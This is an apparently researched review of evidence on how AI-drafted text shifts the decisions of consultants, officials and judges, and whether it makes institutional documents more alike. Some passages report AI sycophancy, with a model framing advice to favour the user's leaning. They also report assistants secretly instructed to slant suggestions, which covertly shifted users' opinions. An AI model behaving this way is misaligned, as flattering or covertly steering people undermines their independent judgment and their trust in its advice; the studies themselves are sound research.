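Surveys address the question more directly, but many cover the wrong people or the wrong task. CommPRO reports that in a 2025 survey by their professional association, nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI at work, but those staff explain strategy to shareholders and usually don't choose it. In another 2025 survey, of 300 senior American executives, 44% said AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned. Their answers concerned a hypothetical case, and SAP, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the result because it sells AI software to large businesses.

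Experiments can directly compare decisions made with and without AI. In the best-known one, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly gave some of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants access to GPT-4. Consultants with access completed 12.2% more of the 18 tasks related to developing a new shoe, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

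A second exercise was closer to a strategic decision. Consultants had to advise a chief executive which of a company's brands to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 60–70% of those with it. So access to the tool changed the recommendation of a sizeable minority, even though they were professionals who had the evidence in front of them. The size of the effect is specific to GPT-4 and to this case, which current models would probably solve. Boston Consulting Group took part in the research and also sells advice on AI, though this result runs against that commercial interest.

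In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months, giving some an AI mentor on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to business performance. Entrepreneurs who were doing well at the start gained about 15%, while those who were doing badly lost about 8%, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. AI advice can therefore change decisions for better and for worse even when its average effect is zero. These findings may not apply to the board of a multinational, where many people handle a proposal before anyone acts on it.

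If thousands of companies consult the same few models, they might receive the same advice. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had LLMs judge two sets of 60 business models and compared the rankings with those of human experts. Single judgments were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings that tended to resemble the experts'. Two companies that each ask once about the same plan could therefore get opposite verdicts, though their results would probably be closer if each averaged many answers.

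That experiment tested how models judge plans, not what they recommend to different companies. To test their recommendations, a researcher could describe pairs of companies that ought to choose differently, such as a bus operator deep in debt and one with cash to invest, and count how often a model recommends the same course to both. Identical advice to companies in the same position would not be a concern, since a good human consultant might give it too.

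## Does an AI draft change what the person who signs it decides?

It can, but the effect varies widely in size between people and tasks. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, access to GPT-4 led a sizeable minority of consultants to recommend the wrong brand. In experiments with the general public, a slanted writing assistant shifted people's opinions as well as their text. Results for officials and judges are more mixed. Most experiments on them gave them numbers, risk scores or short predictions, and few have had them decide from an LLM's draft.

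### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgment, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number unrelated to the question that followed. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

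The anchoring index expresses the strength of the pull:

index = (mean answer after the high anchor − mean answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a group of judges read the same injury claim, each with a draft judgment attached. Half of the drafts propose damages of $40,000 and half propose $80,000. Judges with the low draft award $52,000 on average, and judges with the high draft award $68,000:

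(68,000 − 52,000) ÷ (80,000 − 40,000) = 0.4

An index of 0 means the proposed figure had no effect on the awards, and an index of 1 means the awards differed by as much as the proposed figures did. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates give an index of 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36.

The index measures influence, which isn't always a mistake. Participants should have ignored the wheel because it carried no information, but a draft based on a hundred similar cases is evidence. A judge who considers the draft exactly as reliable as their own estimate should average the two, which produces an index of 0.5. The index also doesn't show how much each draft moved the awards. If judges with no draft would have awarded $52,000, the low draft changed nothing on average and the high draft accounts for the whole gap. Measuring that requires a third group that decides without a draft.

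### Judges and irrelevant numbers

Legal training doesn't remove the effect. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports that anchoring and framing influenced the decisions of 167 American magistrate judges. In one test, judges set damages for a man severely injured in a road accident. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. The request had little merit, but judges who had considered it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the others.

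The best-known experiment of this kind is Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). In it, 52 German legal professionals, most of them early in their careers, read about a shoplifter and then rolled a pair of dice that the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, then chose a sentence. Although they had seen the number come from the dice, they chose an average of 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9. That gives an index of about 0.4 (the 2.5-month difference in sentences divided by the 6-month difference in dice totals).

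Anchoring in general has held up well. The Many Labs project, which repeated psychology experiments with over 6,000 people in 2014, found large effects on all four of its anchoring questions. A 2021 meta-analysis of legal experiments by Bystranowski and colleagues also found an effect on average. The size of the dice effect is much less certain, because the study had only 52 participants and the prison sentences were hypothetical.

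Unlike a dice roll, a draft judgment also gives reasons. Martin (2026), in an opinion piece for lawyers, calls an AI draft "the most seductive anchor imaginable" because it looks like a lawyer's own work. That is plausible, but the dice experiments can't test it. Reasons might make a proposal more persuasive, or they might give a judge something specific to disagree with.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

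Experiments on writing assistants more closely resemble the situation of an official with an AI draft. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. For half of the people with an assistant, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

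A separate group of 500 people rated the opinion in each sentence. Text written with an assistant was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5) closer to the assistant's view than text written alone. The writers' own opinions shifted less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Across the full scale of answers, the shift was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

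If the answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, a randomly chosen user of the favourable assistant has about a 64% chance of being more positive than a randomly chosen person without it. The chance is 56% when d is 0.22, and would be 50% if the assistant had no effect.

The text of participants who took under 160 seconds moved furthest, so some participants probably accepted sentences they didn't believe just to finish quickly. But haste can't explain the whole shift, because the text of people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still moved by d = 0.34.

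The assistant had this effect without writing much of the text. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences unaided, accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant, and produced the rest by mixing its text with their own. Few noticed the slant. Of those who probably disagreed with the assistant, 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who probably agreed. The researchers could only guess who agreed, because they waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought before it, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. This doesn't affect the main comparison, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

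Much of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people in total and published them in March 2026. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with an assistant that favoured testing. Those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone.

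Another group read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without the assistant. Their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. We expect people who refuse every suggestion to be more opposed to testing than average, which makes their shift harder to explain by who ended up in that group.

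The second experiment fixed a weakness of the 2023 study by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned left on some topics and right on others. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved from where they had been weeks earlier towards the assistant's position, while the opinions of people who wrote without it did not.

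It isn't clear why writing with an AI assistant shifts people's opinions. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, adjust their opinions to match it, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily. In the 2023 data, the slant was already in the first sentence, which counts against the idea that the arguments persuaded people gradually.

These results are good evidence that a slanted assistant can change opinions, at least briefly. Neither follow-up measured whether the change lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. The researchers also deliberately chose a strong slant. In the 2023 study, raters found that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant has no instructions to favour minibuses, so its effect on a bus memo should usually be smaller and harder to predict. It may affect emphasis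 more than the conclusion. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people take up an AI's ideas, cites earlier work in which biased suggestions carried over into a text's framing as well as its position.

### Officials, police officers and judges

Suppose a judge who is inclined to award $60,000 reads an AI draft that proposes $80,000, and then awards $70,000. The change has at least three possible explanations. If a clerk's draft with the same figure would have had the same effect, the explanation is anchoring. If the judge checked the draft too little because a machine produced it, the explanation is automation bias. If the judge already suspected that $60,000 was too low, and would have dismissed a draft that proposed $40,000, the explanation is selective acceptance, the tendency to follow advice that suits what one already believes.

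Automation bias can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice or to overlook problems the system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A judge working from a draft judgment could accept a wrong figure or miss a precedent that the draft left out. The size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

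Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective acceptance in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher's performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm had no more influence than the expert. The second, with 904 people, again found no automation bias, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's.

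The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert. If they are right, the result is evidence that officials can resist bad advice, but it may not apply to officials who have had no such warning.

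Dutch police officers were more selective. In the experiment in *‘Just like I thought’*, officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. This gives some protection against a faulty system, but it also means that a fair system would do little to correct a biased officer.

LLMs may make selective acceptance harder to see by adapting their advice to the user. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people worked through economic and social decisions, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. They said which way they were leaning, and the model's framing of its advice disproportionately favoured that leaning. An official who tells a chatbot that the minibuses look best may therefore get a memo in favour of minibuses. The official could accept every word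 without changing their mind, and a researcher might mistake that for complete deference to the chatbot.

The best evidence from a working court concerns risk scores rather than drafts. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly 1,900 first hearings of arrested people in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the court received a score for the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. The scores made little overall difference to bail decisions.

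Such a result could mean that the court ignored the scores, or that the scores usually recommended what the court would have done anyway. In the second case, even a judge who trusted the algorithm completely would have changed few decisions. A judge given a risk score also still has to write the reasons, whereas a draft judgment already includes them.

The one large experiment with judges and an LLM, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), gave most of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges access to an AI assistant. It found no clear change in gender or religious bias in the language of their opinions. An assistant could also affect rulings in other ways, and because the measure adjusted for each case's outcome, it can't show whether the assistant changed who won.

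### Are there reasons not to worry?

An AI draft's influence on a decision is welcome if the draft is better than the judgment it replaces. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, notes that the debate has also drawn attention to the limitations of human judges. One limitation is inconsistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did.

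Anchoring could pass some of this consistency on to judges. If every judge moved 40% of the way towards the same draft sentence, the spread between judges would shrink by 40%. But if the draft were ten months longer than the judges' average sentence without it, the same 40% shift would raise the average by four months. An error in a shared draft affects every case in the same direction, while human judges' errors partly cancel out across a court.

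People can also disagree about which decision is better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which responded to precedent. A draft from that model would probably pull a judge towards precedent. Some lawyers would call this an improvement, and others would say it removes the judgment that judges are there to exercise. Newer models may behave differently.

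Drafts by clerks and lobbyists also anchor decision-makers, and institutions relied on them long before LLMs. This is a good reason not to treat every AI draft as a new threat. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so replacing a clerk's draft with an LLM's might not change the amount of anchoring. Human drafters don't all have the same effect, either. One study, *Does delegation of drafting duties to law clerks result in judgments*, found that whether clerk-drafted judgments sound less confident depends on the clerks' experience, which in some countries can match that of judges. The study examined writing style but not who won.

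The comparison with human drafters is less reassuring when we consider the source of the slant. A minister who receives a bill from a bus company knows what the company wants. But most users in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment didn't notice that their assistant was slanted, and 84% of those whose views it supported thought it was knowledgeable. The same LLM can also draft for thousands of offices, while a clerk works for one judge or a few.

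Small effects from online experiments might disappear when the stakes are real. Participants in the 2023 study earned $1.50 and had no reason to care what happened to their post, whereas a judge's ruling can send someone to prison. The weak effect of risk scores in Dane County is consistent with this, as is the lack of a detected change in the ideology of substantive US bills. But officials don't always give high-stakes decisions careful attention, because they often have too many to make and too little time. In the 2023 study, hurried writers' text moved most.

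Some research suggests that people give machine advice too little weight. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecast, even when the algorithm was more accurate. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite among the public, who relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals in that study gave it less weight than the public did, which made them less accurate. Experienced judges and officials may therefore resist good AI drafts as well as bad ones.

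People can give an AI's advice little weight and still change some of their decisions because of it. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was mostly happy or mostly sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. If officials reacted the same way to an AI that disagreed with them in one case in five, they would change between 6% and 7% of all their decisions.

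The experiment may understate the influence of a first draft, because its participants had already committed to an answer when they saw the AI's. An official who reads a finished memo before thinking about the buses has no answer of their own to defend.

### Remedies

Telling people that the assistant may be biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions in Williams-Ceci's second experiment, whether they were warned before writing or given an explanation afterwards. This is discouraging for institutions that rely on a notice saying that AI can make mistakes. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared during the writing, next to the biased suggestions.

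Explanations don't necessarily help either. Telling the Dutch police officers how the system had reached a recommendation didn't affect their trust in it.

Asking people to think of objections has worked better than warning them. In a 2000 experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, German car experts valued a used car after hearing either a high or a low suggested price. When the researchers asked them what spoke against the suggested price, the gap between the two groups shrank by about two-thirds. A ministry could adopt this with little effort by asking the official to write down the best reason for rejecting the draft's first option. The experiment used a single number, so the method may work less well against a memo that is persuasive throughout. Thomson Reuters also reports some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it. The failed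 warnings suggest that this is difficult when people don't believe the bias has affected them.

Another approach is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs, including this one, that forced people to think first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations alone did, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. An institution would probably have to require such a design, because few users would choose it.

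Some people already choose to decide first and bring in AI afterward. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows particularly well, according to Minnesota Lawyer. Students often bring in AI late as well. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of whether written justifications make students less ready to accept AI suggestions, asked students how they had drafted their proposals before the study. Of the 59 responses that reported AI use, 39 involved improving the writing and only 8 involved generating some or all of the essay. Late use still carries risk, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that even a request to correct grammar could change an essay's argument.

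The design of the tool may matter as much as the user's habits. The weaker effect of the static list in Williams-Ceci's first experiment suggests that people keep more of their own opinion when the AI's arguments are separate from the text they are writing. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that courts should pay attention to how these tools are designed. They discuss two opinions by Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who has asked LLMs what ordinary words mean, and describe interfaces that could reduce uncritical reliance on such answers. Martin similarly advises lawyers to ask the AI to lay out the options before asking it for a draft. A list of options can still leave out the best one, as with the bus memo, but at least it doesn't recommend a particular choice.

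Deciding first protects a judge's opinion from the draft even when the opinion is wrong, and the police experiment suggests that people who decide first follow advice mainly when it agrees with them. If the judge also tells the LLM the decision, the LLM will naturally write a draft that supports it. A judge could instead write down a provisional decision, keep it from the LLM, and ask for the best argument for each side. Comparing the provisional decisions with the final ones would show how often the AI's arguments changed the judge's mind, but not whether the changes were for the better.

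## Do AI drafts make institutions' documents more alike?

If one AI draft can pull an official towards its suggestions, similar drafts could pull thousands in the same direction. In experiments, people who write with an LLM usually produce more similar texts than people who write without one, especially when the LLM supplies the ideas. But hardly anyone has checked whether bills, judgments or policy papers have become more alike since ChatGPT's release.

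### Wording, arguments and conclusions

Homogenization is a fall in variety across documents by different authors. It can affect their wording, arguments or conclusions, and documents can become more alike in one of these without becoming more alike in the others. For example, two judges can use the same stock phrases and reach opposite rulings, and two ministries can recommend the same policy for unrelated reasons.

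Most studies measure similarity with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If two memos have embeddings a and b, their cosine similarity is

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. If one memo's embedding were (3, 4) and another's were (4, 3), the similarity would be 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers average the similarity across every pair of documents. The average mixes topic, wording and ideas, so a rise doesn't show which of them changed.

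Other measures are narrower. The type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary diversity, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. To compare arguments, researchers can have a person or an LLM list the arguments in each document, then count how many appear in no other document. To compare conclusions, they can count how often two documents recommend the same thing. If the conclusion is a number, such as a prison sentence, they can measure how widely it varies between judges.

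Suppose three counties each have a bus route that loses money, and an official in each writes a 300-word memo with two arguments and a recommendation. Without AI, two officials argue that older passengers can't drive, but the other four arguments all differ. One memo recommends a higher subsidy, one a merger with the school bus and one a shorter timetable. The officials then rewrite their memos with the same LLM. All three now argue that flexible services cost less, two argue that older passengers can't drive, and one mentions pupils who need the early bus. Two memos recommend minibuses, and the third still recommends a shorter timetable.

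| Measure | Written alone | Written with the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the three pairs | 0.42, 0.50, 0.58 (average 0.50) | 0.60, 0.66, 0.72 (average 0.66) |
| Different words ÷ all words in the three memos | 405 ÷ 900 = 0.45 | 342 ÷ 900 = 0.38 |
| Arguments that no other memo makes | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Pairs with the same recommendation | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

If the LLM had only polished the officials' sentences, the first two rows might have changed while the last two stayed the same. If the officials had asked it for ideas and then written by hand, the arguments and recommendations might have converged with little change in vocabulary.

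Counts of unique arguments also depend on the number of documents, because each extra memo is another chance for a match. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by calculating how often an argument would look unique in samples of a fixed size. Suppose two memos out of ten share an argument. Among samples of five that include the first memo, the argument looks unique in 5 out of 9, so a small collection makes its writers seem more original than they are.

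### Experiments with writers

The best-known experiments used models that are now out of date. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten questions. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the essays' main points was 0.154 for people writing alone and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The share of distinct points fell from 94% to 88%.

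GPT-3 did not make texts significantly more alike, although it wrote about as much of the text as InstructGPT did (roughly a third). This suggests that training on human feedback, which made models more useful, also made their suggestions less varied. The parts people wrote themselves did not become more alike.

In Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, and some of them could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want the story. But access to ideas also moved each story closer to the average of its group, by less than one point on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of the range among the unaided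 stories.

Doshi and Hauser compare writing stories with AI ideas to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by asking for an idea but the group produces a narrower range of stories. In a ministry, AI could similarly improve every memo while a minister who reads ten of them learns of fewer options than before.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some of them had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without the suggestions and 0.54 with them. Most of the difference came from Indians writing more like Americans. The tool's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, and Indians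 who used the tool described Diwali in more generic terms, with less about worship and more about family gatherings.

The emails are the closest thing in this experiment to office writing. A simple program correctly identified whether the writer was Indian or American for 83% of the emails written without AI, but for only 60% of those written with it, which is little better than guessing. With AI, the Indian writers' type-token ratio, a measure of how varied a text's vocabulary is, rose to the American level. A researcher who measured only the vocabulary of single documents would therefore have seen more variety and missed the homogenization.

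*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of people writing metaphors, found that variety was lost mainly when AI supplied the ideas. When people came up with the ideas themselves, the benefit of having a diverse group of writers remained even with AI assistance. Writing metaphors is very different from drafting transport policy, but the result suggests that asking AI for policy options poses a greater risk to variety than asking it to make a paragraph clearer.

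*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having ten different AI personas generate 300 story plots. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same set-up rather than from the technology itself. This matters for governments because an in-house assistant with one set of hidden instructions gives thousands of officials the same set-up.

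### Do different models give different answers?

Using different companies' models may not preserve variety in institutions' documents. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some models produced identical sentences.

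Those figures are less striking with a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of 0.1–0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70–0.72 even when they express different ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison with unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

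Neither of those studies compared the models with people. "Time is a river" appeared in about 80% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, but it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Wenger and Kenett compared models with people using standard creativity tests. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), they found that LLM answers were substantially more similar to one another than people's answers were, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

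Kim and colleagues provide the evidence most relevant to policy memos, because they counted arguments. They compared 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with answers to the same questions from five companies' LLMs. About 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 3.4% of the LLMs'. LLM essays that shared a main argument were also more likely than such human essays to support it with the same reasons. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five LLMs recommended keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility, a position taken by only two of the nine human writers.

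This contrast probably overstates what would happen in a ministry. Newspaper editors invite contributors who will disagree, but officials in one department work from the same brief and report to the same boss. The researchers also reduced each LLM to one representative argument per debate, which may have hidden some variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind compare pure AI text with pure human text, while officials usually mix the two.

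Asking for variety helps, but less than it seems to. When Kim and colleagues told the LLMs to make their essays as different as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced about half of the arguments the human writers had made. All five models together produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person had made. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that rewording a request made answers more varied on embedding measures but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. An official who asks for "original options" may mostly get the usual ones in new words.

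### Evidence from published documents

*Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), often cited as evidence that AI makes real publications more alike, supports that claim less well than its size suggests. The study ran three AI detectors on more than 40,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 and reported that AI use was leading to "more uniform writing styles", particularly in local media. The large sample supports the finding that AI use increased, but the claim about uniformity rests on about 600 paragraphs that GPTZero had most confidently classed as human or AI.

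In the human-written paragraphs, an index of word richness averaged 55 for local outlets and 67 for major ones. In the AI-written paragraphs, it averaged 75 and 77, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2. The group averages converged, but this doesn't show that individual articles became more alike. Paragraph length could also explain part of the change. The AI paragraphs contained about 24% more modifiers, 23% more function words and 24% more nouns and punctuation marks, as we would expect if they were simply about a quarter longer.

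*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested for a trend more directly by tracking how much writing complexity varied in Reddit posts, news articles and scientific preprints before and after LLMs became common. Changes in AI use helped predict later changes in this variation for Reddit and the preprints, but this doesn't prove that AI caused them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of computer science papers, reports that what appears to be the same research covered 880,000 texts and found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

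Texts can become more alike in style while becoming more varied in content. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared human news articles with imitations written by AI agents. The AI articles on a given topic were more standardised in style, but the study reports that such imitation can make coverage more varied in meaning.

No published study seems to have measured whether LLMs have made bills, judgments or policy papers more alike. Atkinson and O'Bryan measured how much government text looked AI-written, not how much the documents resembled one another. Their low figures for formal policy documents suggest that any effect on the wording of those documents is still small, though the arguments in them could still have become more alike.

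The nearest evidence comes from American federal rulemaking. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments and asked LLMs to comment on proposed rules. Only 18–30% of the LLMs' points matched points that people had made. The LLMs' comments covered a broad range of issues in general terms, with fewer citations and no experience of living under the rules. Most models' comments agreed most often with those from government and industry, and least often with those from labour unions. If unions, companies and residents all used LLMs to draft their comments, agencies would probably hear fewer distinct objections. That could affect the rules, because agencies sometimes copy commenters' words. According to an LLM comparison of the texts, they did so with 26% of the comments that the researchers had matched to newly added provisions.

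### Copying before LLMs

Institutions copied text long before they had chatbots. For decades, American state legislators have introduced model bills written by business and advocacy groups, and states adopt some uniform laws so that the same rules apply everywhere. The Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, many of them from organised campaigns that gave people a template to submit. High similarity today is therefore no evidence of AI use, and researchers need to compare it with the level before 2022 and with any trend that had already begun by then.

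Outsiders can trace bills copied from model legislation more easily than bills drafted with AI. A copied bill shares long passages with its source, so text-matching software can link it to a group with a known interest. Two bills that legislators draft separately with an LLM may have the same exception, or the same gap, without sharing a sentence. The resemblance may be unintentional, and text-matching software won't find it.

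Legal text also has set forms, which raise the similarity of any two documents and can hide changes in substance. A researcher could remove standard clauses and quotations, then mask details such as place names and sums of money. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), six LLMs' comments on student essays were 27–50% more similar to one another than teachers' comments were, and the gap grew to 48–59% after the researchers masked superficial variation. The effect of changes in the law is harder to remove. If a supreme court issues a major precedent, hundreds of judgments will soon cite it and repeat its reasoning, whether or not the judges use AI.

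### Should judgments be more alike?

In common law countries, judges develop the law through written reasons that later courts rely on as precedent. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column on a Canadian legal website, argues that the law is richer because judges reach their conclusions through different reasoning. A judge who starts from an LLM's summary of the facts or the law is partly editing machine text. The column warns that if many judges do this with the same few models, their reasoning could converge and the law could develop more slowly.

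The argument for consistency is at least as old. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not get different sentences just because they had different judges. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a "Legal Inconsistency Coefficient" that other researchers developed to measure such disparities. It argues that variation between judges is a stable feature of how individual judges behave, and notes that most research on predicting judgments treats it as a flaw. Even Slaw's column accepts that some conformity is good, and cites a dissertation by the Canadian lawyer Jon Khan that calls for more standardised written reasons.

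The arguments for consistency and for variety conflict less than they appear to. Consistency matters most in the outcomes of similar cases, while variety is most useful in the reasoning on questions the law hasn't settled. A standard format for routine rulings could support consistent outcomes without reducing that variety. The remaining disagreement is over who sets the standard. Judges can debate a court committee's template, but an LLM's habits come from its training data and its developer's choices, and nobody selected them with courts in mind.

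Judgments could also become more varied. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that AI will often make judicial writing "zestier, more diverse, and less deliberative". The essay is openly speculative, but the prediction is plausible because a judge can ask an LLM for almost any style. However, the essay also cites research showing that US Supreme Court opinions grew longer, included more citations and became more similar to one another as the justices gained law clerks and laptops. An increase in similarity after 2022 could continue that trend.

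A reader's comment under Slaw's column proposes tracking, from before AI drafting to the present, how similar judgments in comparable cases are and how many different authorities judges cite. If judges relied on LLMs for research, a growing share of citations might go to the same few cases.

### Shared errors

Fifty councils can publish bus policies in the same bland prose with little harm, but if all fifty overlook passengers who can't book by phone, those passengers lose their buses. No council can then notice the mistake by comparing its policy with its neighbours'. Many institutions rely on such comparisons, or on second opinions, to catch errors, and these checks work only if the people involved make different mistakes.

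Suppose that each judge on a three-member panel decides 20% of cases wrongly, and that the errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two judges are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Now suppose that all three follow the same LLM, which is wrong in only 15% of cases. Each judge is now more accurate, but all three make mistakes in the same cases, so the panel is also wrong 15% of the time. Real judges fall somewhere between these two extremes, but the example shows how better individual decisions can produce worse collective ones. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's more general result that this can happen when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm. It also cites research which found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Newer models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share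 a larger proportion of them.

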